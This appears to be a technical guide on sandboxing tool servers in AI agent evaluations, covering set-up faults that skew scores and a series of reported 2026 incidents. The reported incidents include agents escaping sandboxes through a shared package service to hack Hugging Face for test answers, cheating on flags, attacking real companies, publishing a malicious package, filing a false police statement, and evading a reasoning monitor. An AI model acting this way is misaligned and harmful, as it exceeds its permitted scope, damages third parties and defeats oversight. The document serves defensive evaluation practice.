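AISI recommends the sandbox function for tools that need to work with the host system securely, such as Git, file or code-execution tools. This rule is too narrow for third-party code, where even a map server should run in a sandbox.

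The guide's example for the sandbox function installs the tool server while building the container image, so the server can start after the container loses internet access. The example doesn't pin a version, and it gives a file server access to the container's entire filesystem, which is reasonable only if the container holds nothing the agent shouldn't see.

An operator can use `mcp_tools()` to choose which of a server's tools the model can call. This limits the agent but not the server's own code.

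Inspect's usual agent loop runs outside the sandbox and calls the model from there, so the sandbox doesn't need access to the model API or its key. If an agent program such as Claude Code runs inside the sandbox, Inspect's agent bridge can relay its model requests to the evaluation program.

Like Inspect, GrantBox keeps the agent's loop outside the sandbox. They differ mainly in how calls reach the server. Inspect still uses standard input and output (stdio) across the sandbox boundary, so a stdio server doesn't need its own network port, which leaves less to secure.

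### When a set-up fault looks like a result

Suppose one group of workers starts the issue-tracker server without HTTPS_PROXY. The server can't reach the tracker, the agent can't complete its tasks, and the scorer records failures. If another model runs on workers where the variable is set, it will appear better.

To detect this fault, the controller has to make a real call, such as reading a known issue, through the same entry and from inside the same sandbox. Listing the server's tools wouldn't reveal the fault, because most servers can do that without contacting the service behind them.

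When evaluation runs share an issue tracker account, one run can make another pass or fail wrongly. If run A closes issue 12 and run B has the same task, run B can pass without doing anything, because the scorer finds the issue closed. Run C, which has to count the open issues, gets the wrong number and fails. If the account has a request limit, a busy run can also cause failures in the others.

A leftover file can make a model look more capable than it is, because a later run can copy a solution that an earlier run saved in a shared folder. This happened on a large scale at OpenAI, where agents left notes for each other in a package service that many runs shared. Of the tasks the agents discussed there during the July incident, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

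OpenAI's scorer made this worse. The test, ExploitGym, asks the agent to find a flaw in a program and use it to retrieve hidden text called a flag. Most of the agents involved had obtained the correct flag by cheating. The published version checks that the agent used the intended flaw, but OpenAI's internal version didn't, so a copied flag could count as a success.

| Fault | Likely wrong score | Check |
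|---|---|---|
| Missing proxy variable | Failure | Make one real tool call before the run |
| Shared account | Success or failure | Run an agent that does nothing, which should fail every task |
| Leftover file | Success | Leave a random marker after one run and search for it in the next |
| Unsolvable task | Failure | Run a known solution through the same worker |
| Answer inside the sandbox | Success | Search the sandbox for the answer before the agent starts |

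The agent that does nothing has to run alongside ordinary runs so that they can change the shared account. The controller should remove the known solution afterwards so that it doesn't become a leftover file itself.

If a fault starts during a run, the controller should record the run as invalid, not as a failure, and repeat it. The operator needs to set this rule before seeing any scores and apply it to every model, because repeating only the disappointing runs would raise the score unfairly. A run in which the agent breaks its own server is still a valid result, so the logs need to record what caused each fault. Comparing failure rates between workers is another easy check. If 40% of tasks fail on one machine and 10% fail on the others, the machine is the more likely cause.

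There is little evidence of how often such faults affect published scores. The closest figure in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is for training environments. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that included broken tasks, misconfiguration and opportunities to cheat. Some of the flagged environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The figure covers several kinds of fault, so it gives only a rough idea of the rate in evaluations.

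In training, such faults can also change the model's behavior. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It hadn't misbehaved to that degree before this training.

A set-up fault can also lead an agent to use a real system. ITmedia reports in *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* that, in one Anthropic evaluation, the testers' copy of a government form wouldn't open. An unreleased model then went to the real agency's website and submitted the form there.

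### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running the ExploitGym test on several models, including an unreleased research model. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could use an internal package service that did. Agents exploited flaws in this service to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

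The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Some also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. They gained administrator access to a research cluster within OpenAI. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI had already tried to repair the package service by blocking a known route, removing exposed credentials and rebuilding the service. But the sandboxes could still use the service, which could still reach the internet. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day OpenAI says it completed the rebuild.

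OpenAI later added controls so that one compromised service can't provide a route to the internet by itself. It also requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning during tests that involve tools. It estimates that such monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

For most tool servers, a worker can avoid this weak point by installing every package before the run, so the sandbox doesn't need a package service while the agent is working. If a task requires the agent to install software, a read-only set of packages for that run is safer than a service that all runs share.

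### Anthropic's disclosure

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes six runs in which models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Irregular had supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking through anything.

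In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Across four runs, it extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model compromised a third organisation and stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

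Anthropic's later assessment added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, criticised it for taking about three months to notice the earliest incident known at the time; the January incident went unnoticed for longer.

Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. It now says it shouldn't have relied so heavily on those statements. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Both explanations can be true, since the models behaved badly and Anthropic still thinks a closed network would have prevented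 all four incidents.

### Meta and Irregular's other customers

Irregular, the evaluator, worked for several AI companies, so its mistakes affected more than one of them. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also operated the environment behind an incident Meta disclosed. Irregular says only that "a few of our customers" were involved, and that the later disclosures concern the same problem as the one from 30 July.

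Internet access was mistakenly on in that test, and the fictional company's name matched a real domain that Irregular's background check had missed. Models found weaknesses in the real site, extracted credentials and reached a production database. In one run, a model moved on to another site with a similar name and obtained credentials that someone had posted there publicly.

Irregular disabled the test, reviewed its logs and made sure the affected parties were notified. It now plans to document each test's set-up with its customers and to recheck fictional names before every run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. That check is useful but wouldn't protect other sites. Anthropic's incidents involved several scenarios, all of which had the open connection.

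Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At a rate of one in 10,000, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 random transcripts for a 95% chance of finding an incident. But an open connection exists whether or not an agent misuses it, so a single connection attempt from the sandbox before the first run would reveal it.

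### Tests that allow internet access

Irregular argues that realistic cybersecurity tests sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. A test by AISI in July shows the risk. AISI deliberately enabled internet access, turned off the providers' cybersecurity filters, and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running Anthropic and OpenAI models. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real GitHub project. The attempt failed, AISI found no resulting harm, and no model escaped its sandbox.

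Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* summarises further findings that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. When Anthropic restarted the run from one particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The choice of model clearly matters, but an operator testing a new model can't know beforehand whether it will behave like Mythos 5 or like the others.

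On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also acted on real websites outside cybersecurity tests, during other evaluations and internal use. According to ITmedia, one model submitted an invented witness statement to a police form about an unsolved murder. The police system classed it as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic considered the harm minor, but decided to cut off internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards worked.

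Most tests of tool servers don't need the open internet. A test project on the issue tracker, or a copy of the tracker inside the sandbox, is realistic enough to show whether an agent can manage issues. When a test needs an outside service, the operator can allow only that host and use a test account.

### Anthropic's rules for evaluators

After these incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of rules:

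- By default, the sandbox has no internet access and can connect only to the model's API, with the API keys outside.
- Evaluators verify this configuration before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Evaluators confirm that each task is solvable.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope, and gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment.
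- A monitor follows the run and ends it if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

Checking that tasks are solvable improves safety as well as scores, because agents often try other methods when the intended one doesn't work. Accurate prompts also help, because an agent that is told it has no internet access and then finds a connection may conclude that the websites it sees are part of the test.

Anthropic found in its own tests that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 package incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. A simple network alarm is a useful addition. An evaluation worker should contact only the hosts on its list, so the controller can end the run at the first attempt to reach any other host, regardless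 of how the model explains the attempt.
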